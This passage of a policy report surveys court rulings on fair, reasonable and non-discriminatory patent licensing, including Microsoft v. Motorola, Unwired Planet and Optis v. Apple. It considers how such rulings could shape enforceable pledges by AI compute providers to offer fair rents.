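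The yearly total depends on which of Motorola's demands one counts. According to JD Supra, Microsoft said that the rates Robart eventually set came to about $1.8 million a year, less than one-twentieth of a percent of Motorola's first demands. That implies Motorola first sought more than $3.6 billion a year, which is plausible because in its video letter it applied 2.25% to the price of every Windows PC. At trial Motorola's expert asked for much less. He capped the video royalty at $100 million to $125 million a year and put Wi-Fi at $36 million to $54 million, after deducting what Motorola would owe for Microsoft's patents. Robart's rates came to about 1% of the expert's total.

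Microsoft sued on 9 November 2010, eleven days after the second letter. Motorola then asked a court in Wisconsin to stop Microsoft from using Motorola's video patents, asked the US trade commission to block imports of the Xbox, and sought a ban on sales in Germany. Because of the threatened ban, Microsoft moved its European distribution centre for Windows and the Xbox from Germany to the Netherlands.

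### From a letter to a contract

Motorola made its licensing promises in letters to the IEEE and the ITU, not to Microsoft, so Microsoft had to show that the letters were contracts and that a third party could enforce them.

The ITU sends each owner of a relevant patent a form with three options. The owner can license the patent for free, license it on RAND terms, or make no promise, in which case the ITU must keep the technique out of the standard. The IEEE asks for a similar letter. Motorola chose RAND terms and promised the ITU licences for "an unrestricted number of applicants" worldwide.

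A contract generally needs an exchange, and Motorola got its patented techniques written into the two standards in return for its promise. Judge Marsha Berzon of the federal appeals court for the western states made this point in a 2012 ruling quoted by Courthouse News. Robart had already held in February 2012 that Motorola had an enforceable contract with each organisation.

He also held that Microsoft could enforce both contracts as a third-party beneficiary. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it, but there is an exception for someone they meant to benefit. The organisations had obtained the promise for companies that make Wi-Fi equipment and video software, such as Microsoft. Microsoft did not have to prove that it had read the letters or relied on them, which is the hardest part of a promissory estoppel claim.

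Motorola accepted that Microsoft was a beneficiary of its promise but, according to the law firm JMBM (2012), argued that it had promised only to negotiate in good faith. The documents gave this argument some support. The ITU's policy left negotiations to the companies concerned, and some of Motorola's letters to the IEEE said that it "is prepared to grant" licences, while other letters said "will grant". Robart rejected the argument and ruled that Motorola ultimately had to grant a RAND licence, although its opening offer could be above RAND terms if made in good faith.

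Neither organisation had defined "reasonable". Robart could still enforce the promise because only the price was missing. The patents were identifiable, any number of companies could use them at the same time, and a licence would last until they expired. Musk's post about "fair terms and pricing" leaves far more than the price unspecified.

The contract also applied outside the United States. In April 2012 Robart barred Motorola from enforcing any ban it won in Germany until he had decided whether such bans were compatible with its promise. A German court granted one, and that September Berzon's court upheld Robart's order, reasoning that Motorola had promised licences worldwide and that an American court could enforce that promise without applying German patent law. This matters for compute because a provider's data centres may be in several countries.

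### How Robart set the rate

To decide whether Motorola had made its offers in good faith, a jury needed to know roughly what a RAND royalty would be. Judge Robart heard eighteen witnesses in November 2012 and published his findings on the royalty in April 2013, in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2013).

Microsoft wanted Robart to price each patent by how much better it was than the best alternative the engineers could have chosen. He thought this helpful in principle but nearly impossible to calculate, because replacing one technique in a standard means changing others, and most standards bodies forbid members to discuss licence terms in advance for fear of antitrust lawsuits. He preferred Motorola's proposal, which was to imagine the two companies negotiating a licence and ask what they would have agreed.

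American courts already used this method for patent damages, with a list of fifteen factors from Georgia-Pacific v. U.S. Plywood (1970). Robart adapted the list to a company that had promised to license everyone. He dropped the owner's policy of refusing licences and whether the two companies were competitors, since an owner bound by RAND may not charge a rival more for being a rival. The imagined negotiators would price what the patents added to the standard and what the standard's features added to the product. They would exclude the value created by the standard's wide adoption, because charging for that is hold-up.

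Robart then looked at real licences for comparison and gave none of them much weight. The cordless-phone maker VTech had agreed to pay Motorola exactly 2.25%, but as part of a settlement in which it also paid $12 million over other patents. It signed shortly before a hearing at which Motorola cited the deal as evidence that its rate was reasonable, and had since paid only trivial royalties at that rate. Motorola's licence with the maker of the BlackBerry phone mixed the Wi-Fi and video patents with much stronger mobile-phone patents, and also settled a lawsuit. Three older licences covered mostly expired patents.

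For video he used a patent pool, an arrangement in which owners license their patents together at one price and divide the income. Motorola had helped to design the H.264 pool and then stayed out of it. The pool had more than 1,100 licensees, which suggested that its price was one users would accept. Robart calculated the rate in three steps:

1. If Motorola and the other known patent owners had joined, Motorola's share would have been 0.185 cents per unit.
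2. Members also get access to each other's patents. A Microsoft executive had written that the company paid the pool about twice what it received, so Robart valued this access at twice the royalty.
3. Adding the two gives 0.185 + 0.370 = 0.555 cents.

The second step is weak because it applies one company's blog remark to a different company. Robart said he had no better evidence.

For Wi-Fi he averaged three estimates.

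| Evidence | Cents per unit | Used in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola's share of a smaller Wi-Fi patent pool, tripled as for video | 6.114 | 6.114 |
| The 1% royalty that Marvell, which makes the Xbox's Wi-Fi chip, pays for chip designs | 3 to 4 | 3.5 |
| A 2003 valuation by Motorola's consultants, divided by 25 because they had overrated the patents | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | | **3.471** |

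The appeal judgment prints the Wi-Fi rate as 3.71 cents, but the arithmetic confirms 3.471.

The last check was on total royalties. At least 92 companies owned essential Wi-Fi patents. Even on the expert's reduced figures, Motorola wanted 1.15% to 1.73% of the price of an Xbox. If all 92 had asked for the same, Microsoft would have owed between 106% and 159% of the console's price for Wi-Fi alone. For video, the same calculation with 52 owners came to between 35% and 44%. Robart held that a rate that so clearly caused this problem, known as royalty stacking, could not be RAND.

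Robart also gave a range for each rate, because more than one price can be reasonable. Video ran from 0.555 to 16.389 cents and Wi-Fi from 0.8 to 19.5 cents, so the top was almost 30 times the bottom for video and 24 times for Wi-Fi. Motorola's demand of $6 was 30 times the top of the Wi-Fi range, so rough estimates were enough to judge it. Most compute disputes would need more precise estimates, because a provider could ruin a developer by doubling its rent and still be well inside a range that wide.

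### The verdict and the appeal

In September 2013 a jury unanimously found that Motorola had broken its contracts and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million: $11.49 million for moving the distribution centre and $3.03 million for fighting Motorola's attempts to ban Microsoft's products. Microsoft could not claim for overpayment because it had never paid the 2.25%. It had offered $6.8 million for its past use of the patents at Robart's rates, but Motorola had not accepted.

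The letters did not mention lawsuits, but Microsoft won this part of the case through the duty of good faith, which Washington law, like that of most states, reads into every contract. The jury could consider, among other things, Motorola's motives and whether its conduct was commercially reasonable or defeated the purpose of the promise. Motorola had sought the bans as soon as its 20-day offers ran out, even though a RAND royalty would have compensated it fully, so the jury could infer that it wanted the bans to extract a higher price. The jury also heard that the Federal Trade Commission had investigated the same conduct.

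The appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2015. In *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.*, Berzon (2015) rejected Motorola's argument that the constitutional right to petition the courts protected its lawsuits. She reasoned that a company can give up that right by contract, because otherwise nobody could enforce a settlement. Motorola also complained that Robart had used recent evidence instead of setting his hypothetical negotiation at a past date. Berzon replied that Motorola had relied on recent evidence itself and had never said which date was correct.

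She did not ban injunctions altogether. A patent owner might still seek one against a user who refuses a RAND offer, which gives some protection against hold-out. She also did not decide whether a judge may set a RAND rate over a party's objection, because Motorola had agreed in June 2012 that Robart should decide the terms. Motorola tried to withdraw from that agreement a month later. A brief published by the legal news site Groklaw (2013) gives Motorola's argument that it and the standards bodies never meant to let an outsider impose terms that Motorola had not negotiated.

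### Apple and TCL

Apple used the same theory against Motorola in Wisconsin without success. In August 2012 Judge Barbara Crabb held that Apple, too, could enforce Motorola's promises to the IEEE and ETSI as a third-party beneficiary, according to a letter from Microsoft (2012) to the appeals court. Apple then asked her to set a rate, but days before the November trial it said it would pay that rate only if it was no more than $1 per phone. Otherwise, it would keep the right to refuse and continue litigating. Crabb dismissed the case because her rate would not have settled the dispute and would only have strengthened Apple's position in the next round of talks.

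Her objection would apply to a developer that asked a judge to set a fair rent but reserved the right to leave if the rent was too high. A compute pledge could avoid this by requiring the developer to accept the judge's rent for a minimum period, perhaps a year. But some developers have good reasons to want an exit, as Anthropic did when it signed contracts that it could leave on 90 days' notice.

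TCL v. Ericsson raised the question that Berzon had left open, because Ericsson, unlike Motorola, had not given up its right to a jury. TCL, a Chinese phone maker, asked a federal court in California to set FRAND terms for Ericsson's patents. In 2017 the judge, sitting without a jury, set royalties for future sales and ordered TCL to pay about $16.4 million for past unlicensed sales. In December 2019 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, set the decision aside. It treated the payment for past sales as compensation for infringement, so the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gave the parties a right to have a jury decide the amount. The court also set aside the future royalties because they rested on some of the same findings.

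A provider could prevent this by stating in the pledge that a judge or arbitrator will decide all questions of price, past and future, and by giving up its right to a jury. Customers who sued under the pledge would accept the same condition. Federal courts generally enforce jury waivers that a company makes knowingly.

### Who could receive a compute pledge

Microsoft's claim succeeded because Motorola had made its promise in writing to a specific party and had received something in return. SpaceX and Nvidia made their recent promises to no one in particular. A compute provider could copy Motorola's arrangement in three ways.

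A provider could sign a letter to an industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The association would not need to police the promise. Microsoft was able to sue even though the IEEE expressly refuses to judge whether licence terms are reasonable. It is harder to find something to give the provider in return. The ITU could leave Motorola's technique out of the standard, but no association can keep a provider's data centres out of the market. Members could instead exchange promises, with Google making its pledge in return for Microsoft's. That is enough for a contract, but competing providers would have to avoid agreeing on prices, which antitrust law forbids. The form would have to leave "reasonable" undefined, as the IEEE's and the ITU's do.

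A government has more to offer, including land, grid connections, subsidies and contracts for its own computing. But American courts presume that members of the public cannot sue to enforce a government contract, even one that benefits them. In Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal health department to cap prices for hospitals and clinics serving poor patients. A county sued over alleged overcharging, but the Supreme Court refused to let it enforce the agreements because they only repeated duties in a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue. No statute sets a fair price for compute, so a developer's case would be somewhat stronger. Even so, the agreement should state that customers may enforce it. Otherwise enforcement would be left to officials, as it was with Nvidia's Mellanox commitments in China.

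The simplest choice may be a deed, a signed and witnessed document that English law enforces even if the signer receives nothing in return. A provider can sign one alone for the benefit of a class of people. Bidders in Australian takeovers do this routinely, so that every shareholder of the target company can sue if the bidder does not pay. A compute provider could name its beneficiaries as, for example, any company that develops AI models, can pay the published price and has asked for at least 1,000 chips. Many American states have removed the special force that such documents once had, so an American provider would do better to choose English law in the deed or take a small payment from each customer that registers.

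A deed removes the need for an exchange, but it doesn't make vague terms clear. The deed would have to state a quantity of chips, or a rule for dividing capacity during a shortage, because a judge can supply a missing price far more easily than a missing quantity.

### What carries over to the price and the remedy

An imagined negotiation would work for compute if the pledge specified its date. In the earlier example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, a new tenant would pay $4.5 billion and SpaceX demands $6.2 billion. If the judge imagines the companies negotiating on the day they first signed, the price will be close to $3.1 billion. It will be about $4.5 billion if the judge imagines SpaceX negotiating on renewal day with a developer that has not yet moved in. Either date removes the $1.7 billion of hold-up. The later one seems fairer to providers, who would otherwise bear the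 whole cost of a tightening market.

Comparable contracts would be harder to find. Robart excluded licences that companies had signed to end a lawsuit or as part of a larger bundle. Many of the largest compute contracts come with an investment, as Microsoft's sale of Azure capacity to Anthropic did, and the price of the servers may reflect the price of the shares. A judge who followed Robart's rule would have to discard these contracts or separate the price of the compute from the investment, and Motorola failed to make that kind of separation with the BlackBerry licence. Rentals by smaller cloud companies with no stake in their customers would be better evidence, though they cover smaller clusters.

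The duty of good faith may not apply to compute pledges. In English v. Fischer (1983), the Texas Supreme Court refused to read that duty into every contract. The sales code imposes the duty on sales of goods, which would cover Nvidia's chips but probably not servers that SpaceX rents out under Texas law. A pledge governed by Texas law would have to spell out the conduct it forbids, such as threatening to end service to win a higher price.

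Microsoft also had an advantage over most compute customers, because it had no licence from Motorola that could have replaced the promise it was suing on. A developer that already rents servers has signed a contract, and the provider will argue that the contract's whole-agreement clause cancels the pledge. A pledge meant to protect existing customers would have to state that no supply contract overrides it unless the customer gives up its rights in a term that names the pledge.

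## Huawei v. ZTE and Unwired Planet v. Huawei: how courts set fair terms

Motorola asked for so much that Judge Robart needed only a rough estimate of a fair royalty to reject its demand. Most disputes over fair terms are harder to decide. The patent owner says it has offered a fair price and the manufacturer is stalling, while the manufacturer says it would pay a fair price but has not been offered one. European courts have had to decide how each side must behave while they disagree and what happens if they never agree.

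### The negotiating steps

Huawei owned a patent essential to 4G mobile networks and had promised ETSI to license it on FRAND terms. ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, sold 4G products in Germany without paying. After talks between the two companies failed, Huawei asked a German court for an injunction in April 2011, according to CMS Law-Now's *Competition law regulation of IP markets* (2015).

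The German court could follow either of two rules. Under Germany's Orange Book decision of 2009, described in Wolters Kluwer's *ECJ rips up Orange Book! New standards in Europe for SEP injunctions*, a user could resist an injunction only if it had offered unconditionally to take a licence and was already behaving like a licensee. The European Commission was easier on users in its cases against Samsung and Motorola. It objected when a patent owner that had promised FRAND terms sought an injunction against a company willing to accept them.

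The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice which rule to apply, and in July 2015 the Court set out a sequence of its own:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The user answers diligently and in good faith, without delaying tactics. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a specific written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
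5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a user that is already selling products provides security for the royalties, such as a bank guarantee.
6. The two sides may agree to let an independent third party fix the royalty.

A dominant owner that seeks an injunction without first taking its required steps abuses its position, and a user that skips its own steps can no longer raise that abuse as a defence. The sequence applies only to orders that stop sales or recall products. An owner may sue for payment for past use at any time because such a claim does not keep a competitor's products off the market, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-170/13* (2015) explains.

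The Court's steps help a judge decide who is at fault when the parties have not agreed on a FRAND royalty, but the Court did not say what a FRAND royalty is. For a compute customer, the most useful step would be the duty to make a written offer that explains the price. SpaceX's disclosed exit clauses do not require it to name a new price when it gives notice.

### Who is a willing licensee

German courts, which hear many of Europe's patent cases, now judge the user's conduct as a whole instead of checking each step. In Sisvel v. Haier (2020), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a user must say clearly that it will take a licence on whatever terms turn out to be FRAND, and must then help to reach an agreement. Haier, a Chinese maker of phones and appliances, had waited more than a year before answering the first notice of infringement, and the court considered it unwilling.

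German courts now require a patent user to put up money as well as say it is willing to take a licence. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this in January 2026, when it rejected an appeal by the phone maker HMD against the patent owner VoiceAge. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that HMD had answered offers slowly and had provided security well below the royalty it had itself proposed. The European Commission had criticised the German approach in the same case and encouraged the judges to send the question back to the Court of Justice, but they declined.

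Two days later a Munich court ruled against the computer maker ASUS, saying it would not fully examine whether an owner's offer was FRAND until the user had deposited an amount reflecting that offer. Suppose an owner asks for $10 a phone when $1 would be fair, and the manufacturer has sold ten million phones. The manufacturer would have to deposit $100 million before the court fully examined whether it owed only $10 million. It would get the excess back if it won, but a small company that couldn't raise the deposit might have to settle.

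The German courts have good reason to ask for a deposit, since it discourages hold-out. But the Munich rule lets the patent owner set the size of the deposit, which is hard to defend in a case about whether the owner is asking too much.

### A worldwide licence or an injunction

Unwired Planet, a company that licensed patents but made no phones, had acquired a large patent portfolio from Ericsson. In 2014 it sued Huawei, Samsung and Google in London over five essential patents and one non-essential patent, as Haseltine Lake Kempner's *Unwired Planet v Huawei* recounts. Samsung and Google settled. Huawei said it would take a licence, but only for Unwired Planet's British patents, while Unwired Planet wanted to license its patents worldwide.

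Judge Colin Birss ruled in April 2017 that a worldwide licence was the FRAND one, because sensible companies in the phone business do not negotiate country by country. He then set its terms, including a royalty of about 0.05% of the selling price for 4G phones in the main markets, roughly a quarter of the 0.2% Unwired Planet had first asked for. Huawei could sign that licence or face an injunction against selling the infringing products in Britain.

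The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the trial judge's ruling in August 2020. Its authority to set a worldwide price came from the patent owner's promise to ETSI, which it treated as a contract that Huawei could enforce, much as Judge Robart had treated Motorola's letters. Huawei argued that Unwired Planet needed only money because it had no products to protect. The Court replied that without the threat of an injunction, a manufacturer could keep infringing until the owner had sued it patent by patent in every country.

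The Court also rejected Huawei's complaint that Unwired Planet had sued before making a FRAND offer. It held that the steps from Huawei v. ZTE were mostly guidance, though a patent owner must give notice before seeking an injunction. Unwired Planet had shown its willingness by offering to license on whatever terms the court considered FRAND.

Critics object that a British judge set the price of patents in China and the United States, although Britain was a small part of Huawei's market. Huawei could refuse those terms, but only by giving up British sales. A compute provider could avoid this objection by naming in its pledge the court or arbitrator that would set prices for all its data centres.

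### Two readings of "non-discriminatory"

Samsung had settled with Unwired Planet in July 2016 for a much lower royalty than the one Birss set for Huawei, according to Appleyard Lees' *Unwired Planet v Huawei and Huawei v Conversant*. Huawei argued that it was entitled to the same rate.

Huawei's reading of non-discrimination, which lawyers call "hard-edged", lets any customer claim the best price the patent owner has given to anyone in a similar position. On the "general" reading, the owner must offer everyone a fair rate based on what the patents are worth, but may give some customers a better deal.

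The Supreme Court chose the general reading. It read "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" as a "composite whole", as Freshfields quotes it, and gave weight to ETSI's 1993 removal of a provision resembling a most-favoured-customer clause. According to Bristows, the Court also noted that charging different prices is common and can make economic sense. Unwired Planet, for example, was short of cash when it agreed to Samsung's rate, as Bird & Bird's *UK Supreme Court rules on FRAND approach in Unwired Planet and Conversant* explains. The Court thought competition law was the better tool where different prices do harm.

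The choice would matter a good deal to compute customers. Suppose a provider publishes a price of $4.00 per chip per hour. Developer A rents 100,000 chips for three years and has bargained the price down to $2.50. Developer B rents 5,000 chips for one year and pays the published price. The provider's records show where A's discount of $1.50 came from:

- $0.60 because a three-year contract removes the risk of idle chips;
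- $0.30 because a large order costs less per chip to install and manage;
- $0.60 because A threatened to move to another provider.

| | General reading | Hard-edged reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must decide | Whether $4.00 is a fair price, open to everyone | How much of A's discount its size and contract length explain |
| B's price per chip-hour | $4.00 | $3.40 |
| B's bill for the year | $175.2 million | $148.9 million |

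B cannot simply claim A's $2.50, because the two are not in a similar position, and a strict judge might give B no discount at all. The figure of $3.40 assumes a judge who subtracts the part of A's discount that is due to size and length and gives B the remaining $0.60. On the general reading, B would pay less than $4.00 only by proving that $4.00 was too high. If the judge found that a fair price was $3.60, B would pay that, whatever A paid.

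Jorge Contreras, who proposed the market-reliance theory, and Richard Gilbert, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, defend non-discrimination as a separate duty. In *A Unified Framework for RAND and Other Reasonable Royalties* (2015), published before Birss ruled, they argued that courts should calculate a reasonable royalty the same way whether or not the owner has made a FRAND promise. If they are right, the promise does little to change the royalty a court would set, and much of its value lies in the duty to treat similar licensees alike. Under the general reading, that duty adds almost nothing, because any owner that offers a reasonable rate has already met it.

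The best argument against requiring a seller to pass every discount on to similar customers is that the seller will give fewer discounts. An early customer that takes a risk on a new data centre, as Anthropic did with SpaceX, might never get a low price if every later customer could claim it.

However, the case for a separate duty is stronger for compute. The Supreme Court could tie the FRAND rate to the value of the patents, which is the same whoever uses them. Compute has no equivalent basis for pricing, because a fair rent depends on the length of the contract, the age of the chips and how scarce they are that month. Even a judge who is unsure what a fair price is can see that two similar customers are paying different prices. B would also need to see A's contract to make its case, and providers keep those contracts secret. As a compromise with the general reading, a pledge could commit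 the provider to publish a price list, with separate lines for size and contract length, and offer it to everyone.

### Optis v. Apple

Optis, another company that licenses patents, sued Apple in London in February 2019 over seven British patents, according to Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026). Apple did not want to commit to a licence before it knew the price. In September 2021 the High Court ruled that Optis could have an injunction unless Apple promised to accept whatever terms the court set, and Apple made that promise a month later while keeping its right to appeal, as RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case* describes. The promise solved the problem that had led Judge Crabb to dismiss Apple's case against Motorola, because Apple could no longer see the price before deciding whether to pay it.

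Setting the price was much harder. In 2023 the High Court decided that Apple owed $56.43 million plus interest for a worldwide licence running from 2013 to 2027. The trial judge had rejected the accounting evidence of both sides' experts and used his own method. The Court of Appeal disagreed with that method. In 2025 it set a rate of $0.15 per device based on the most comparable licences and raised the total to $502 million, nearly nine times as much.

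On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court set aside both figures, as McDermott (2026), in *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, reported. Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) lists three errors that it found in the Court of Appeal's decision:

- The Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on a licence between Optis and Google.
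- It had held that if a range of rates would be FRAND, the owner was entitled to the top of the range.
- It had held that courts should always ignore the usual six-year time limit on claims when they set FRAND terms. Business Quarter adds that the Supreme Court nevertheless agreed with the result on Apple's own past sales.

The ruling on ranges probably matters most for compute. At the top of Robart's Wi-Fi range, Motorola would have received more than five times the rate he settled on, and a compute provider entitled to charge the top of a range that wide could defend a very large rent increase. The Google licence shows why licences need to be used carefully as evidence, since two licences from the same patent owner can cover different patents and products and result from very different negotiations.

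George Leggatt, one of the justices, called the outcome "unappealing". Almost eight years after Optis sued, the High Court must set the royalty again, for a licence that runs only until 2027.

### Three courts and one licence

Samsung and ZTE could not agree on how to renew a 2021 licence that let each use the other's patents. Samsung would be the one to pay because it sells far more phones. It sued in London in December 2024 and promised to accept whatever rate the court set, but ZTE made no such promise and preferred a court in Chongqing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK and Chinese Courts Reach Divergent FRAND Determinations in Samsung ZTE Dispute* (2026). Samsung argued for no more than $200 million, and ZTE wanted $731 million.

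In the spring of 2026, courts in London, Chongqing and Munich ruled within days of each other. The Unified Patent Court (UPC), which 18 EU countries share, followed with proposals for a settlement.

| Court | Amount | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| London | $392 million for five years | ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple, adjusted upwards |
| Chongqing | $731 million for six years | Accepted ZTE's offer |
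| Munich | $640 million, if it had needed to set a rate | ZTE's share of an assumed total royalty |
| UPC, Mannheim | $640 million to the end of 2028, or $730 million to the end of 2029 | Proposed to the parties, not ordered |

The different licence periods explain only part of the gap. London's figure is about $78 million a year and Chongqing's is about $122 million, still 55% more.

Courts in London and Munich agreed that ZTE had been in a weak bargaining position when it licensed Apple, because of American sanctions and its inexperience. To correct for this, Judge Richard Meade in London raised the figure he drew from the licence, by 21% according to Comparative Patent Remedies (2026). The Munich judges refused to use the licence at all, though neither party had submitted it to them.

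They assumed instead that a phone maker should pay 8% of a phone's price for all its mobile patents together. Using an average price of $170, they calculated a total of $13.60 per phone and allotted ZTE 5.7% of it, or about $0.77. They cited no evidence for the 8%, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026). At 5%, ZTE's share would have been about $0.48.

Meade ignored Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital because they covered quite different portfolios and because Samsung had probably paid more under the threat of injunctions. The second reason would also give a judge setting a fair rent for compute grounds to distrust contracts that developers signed after a provider had threatened to cut off their access.

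The Munich court granted ZTE an injunction against Samsung even though Samsung had promised to pay what an English judge decided. The Chongqing decision was not yet enforceable when the courts ruled, according to JUVE Patent's *UK judge Meade determines FRAND rate of $392m in Samsung vs ZTE*. A company can therefore do everything one court asks of a willing licensee and still lose its sales in another country.

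Governments have had limited success in settling these conflicts. Chinese courts used to order patent owners not to sue abroad while a Chinese case was under way. In July 2025, arbitrators at the World Trade Organization held that this practice broke the international agreement on intellectual property, according to RPX's *Top SEP Venues Spar over Anti-Suit Injunctions and Jurisdiction* (2025).

The European Commission proposed a regulation on essential patents in 2023. It would have created a public register and sent most disputes to conciliators, who would have had nine months to recommend a royalty before the owner could pursue an injunction. The recommendation would not have bound either side. The European Parliament backed the proposal in 2024, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments. In November 2025, Parliament voted to challenge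 the withdrawal in court, according to WilmerHale.

The regulation's nine-month deadline would have been more useful than its price estimates. The English cases that have settled terms or principles took much longer than that, as did Huawei's case in the EU's top court.

| Case | From first claim to latest major ruling | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei v. ZTE | April 2011 to July 2015: 4 years 3 months | The steps before an injunction, but no royalty |
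| Unwired Planet v. Huawei | March 2014 to August 2020: 6 years 5 months | A worldwide licence or an injunction. The judge set the royalty after three years |
| Optis v. Apple | February 2019 to December 2026: 7 years 10 months | Two royalties, both now set aside |
| Panasonic v. Xiaomi | July 2023 to October 2024: 1 year 3 months | An interim licence until trial |
| Tesla v. InterDigital | December 2023 to July 2026: 2 years 7 months | Tesla may have its case heard, but there are no terms yet |
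| Samsung v. ZTE (London) | December 2024 to spring 2026: about 1 year 5 months | $392 million for five years |

The Tesla case concerned Avanci, which runs a platform that licenses many owners' patents to car makers as a package. Avanci owns no patents and had made no FRAND promise itself, but the UK Supreme Court held that Tesla could still ask a court whether the platform's terms were FRAND (Freshfields, *A big splash in a patent pool!*, 2026). A compute pledge would need a similar rule if a provider sold its capacity through resellers, because otherwise the provider could avoid the pledge by letting the resellers set the price.

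### Interim licences

English judges have tried to reduce the harm from such delays by setting temporary terms. In Panasonic v. Xiaomi, both companies had promised to accept the worldwide licence that the English court would settle, but Panasonic kept seeking injunctions against Xiaomi in Germany and at the UPC. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal concluded that Panasonic could gain nothing legitimate from the injunctions, since it was already going to get a FRAND royalty, and that they could only press Xiaomi to pay more.

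The Court of Appeal declared that a willing patent owner in Panasonic's place would license Xiaomi until the trial. Xiaomi would pay an interim royalty. Once the judge had set the final royalty, whichever side had gained from the difference would repay it, which JD Supra's *5 in '25* calls a "true-up".

The Court of Appeal declared what a willing owner would do, but did not order Panasonic to sign. An owner that refuses therefore has an English judgment against it, which it may not want foreign judges to read. This can put only weak pressure on the owner. In December 2025 Judge James Mellor set interim terms for Acer, ASUS and Hisense to use Nokia's video patents, but he would not declare Nokia an unwilling licensor if it refused them, because he doubted that a declaration would change its mind. Nokia and Hisense signed a licence soon afterwards, while Acer and ASUS continued their cases.

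Mellor set the interim rate midway between the two sides' offers. This method is quick because the judge does not have to decide who is right, but it rewards extreme offers. If a manufacturer offers $2 and the patent owner asks for $10, the interim rate is $6; if the owner asks for $20, it is $11.

Courts outside England have responded in different ways. The Delhi High Court makes some manufacturers put up security while a case continues, according to WilmerHale. In November 2025, a Munich court granted Dolby a preliminary injunction against the streaming company Roku over a video patent, the first such injunction in Europe based on an essential patent.

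German judges and the UPC also see English interim licences as interference. When Amazon sued InterDigital in London over video patents, a Munich court and the UPC's Mannheim division barred Amazon from asking the English court for an interim licence. The Munich judges reasoned that a provisional worldwide licence based on British patents could stop owners from enforcing their German ones. The UPC threatened Amazon with penalties of €50 million for each breach and up to €500,000 a day. In February 2026 it found that Amazon had broken its order and required Amazon to make a declaration to the English judge limiting its request, according to The National Archives' *Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors v Interdigital VC Holdings, Inc & Ors* (2026).

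The English Court of Appeal has tried to ease the tension between courts. In October 2025 it reversed a finding that ZTE had acted in bad faith by preferring a Chinese court, and described the interim licence as a temporary price that would apply whichever court set the final one. An interim licence of this kind would suit a compute pledge well, because its terms could apply before the parties settle which court will hear the case.

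### Why the interim terms matter more for compute

Apple kept selling iPhones throughout the Optis case, while Optis waited for its money. A compute provider, by contrast, can switch off a developer's servers during a dispute. If a judge set a fair rent three years later, the developer would already have lost its users.

In the earlier example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX demands $6.2 billion. Suppose that after a year a judge decides on $4.5 billion, the rent a new tenant would pay. Anthropic owes $54 billion for the year whatever the interim terms, but the amount it must pay during the dispute varies widely with them.

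| Interim rent | Paid each month | Settled at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| The old rent | $3.1 billion | Anthropic pays $16.8 billion more |
| The midpoint | $4.65 billion | SpaceX repays $1.8 billion |
| SpaceX's demand | $6.2 billion | SpaceX repays $20.4 billion |

Under the last row, Anthropic would have to find an extra $37.2 billion within the year, which might force it to settle before the judge ruled. A deposit based on the provider's latest offer, as the Munich courts require, would have much the same effect. Keeping the old rent is safest for the developer, but SpaceX would then in effect be lending it $16.8 billion without security. The midpoint happens to be close to the right answer here, but it wouldn't be if SpaceX had opened by demanding $10 billion.

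A better interim rent would be based on a price neither side controls, such as what smaller cloud companies currently charge for the same chips. The developer could pay the old rent and put the difference between that and the outside price into a blocked account. The provider would know the money was there but could not increase it by asking for more.

Courts sometimes stop a supplier from cutting off a customer even when the supplier has made no fairness pledge. During the 1973 oil crisis, VIP Petroleum told Sky Petroleum, which ran filling stations, that it was ending their ten-year supply contract because Sky had exceeded its credit limit. English courts normally refuse to order the delivery of ordinary goods, since the buyer can get them elsewhere and claim the extra cost. But in Sky Petroleum v. VIP Petroleum (1974), the judge barred VIP from withholding petrol before the trial because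 Sky had little prospect of finding another supplier. A developer cut off in a compute shortage could make the same argument.

But Sky Petroleum could claim that its supplier had broken a long-term contract. A developer whose provider has properly given 90 days' notice has no contract left to protect, so a pledge would have to create the right to stay. The pledge could bar the provider from disconnecting a customer while a dispute over renewal is pending, as long as the customer pays the interim rent on time and has agreed to accept the final rent. A customer that missed a payment would lose this protection, which would guard against hold-out more quickly than any patent court does.

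New customers would get much less from such a clause, because a provider that had to serve a newcomer during a dispute would need to take chips away from another customer, perhaps for longer than the dispute justified. A newcomer would benefit more from a quick decision on whether it is next in the queue.

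## The US Federal Trade Commission's cases on broken licensing promises

A start-up that a compute provider turns away usually can't afford years in court over a fair price, as Huawei, Samsung and Apple could, and it may have no contract to sue on if the provider merely announced its pledge. In the United States, a public agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can sometimes act instead. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can bring a case under Section 5 without having signed a contract or relied on a promise. Customers cannot sue under it.

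The FTC has used Section 5 on its own against at least three patent owners over broken licensing promises, and all three settled. It lost the monopolisation cases that patent owners appealed.

### The $1,000 licence

In 1994 an IEEE working group was writing the standard for Fast Ethernet, which carried data through office networks ten times faster than before. New equipment had to work with millions of older connections, so the group wanted a way for two devices to agree on a speed. National Semiconductor, a chip maker, offered a technique called NWay. Other companies had competing techniques, and the group also considered leaving the feature out. National told the group's chair in a letter that if the IEEE chose NWay, it would license the technique for a one-time fee of $1,000 to anyone who asked. The IEEE chose NWay, and Fast Ethernet became the dominant standard.

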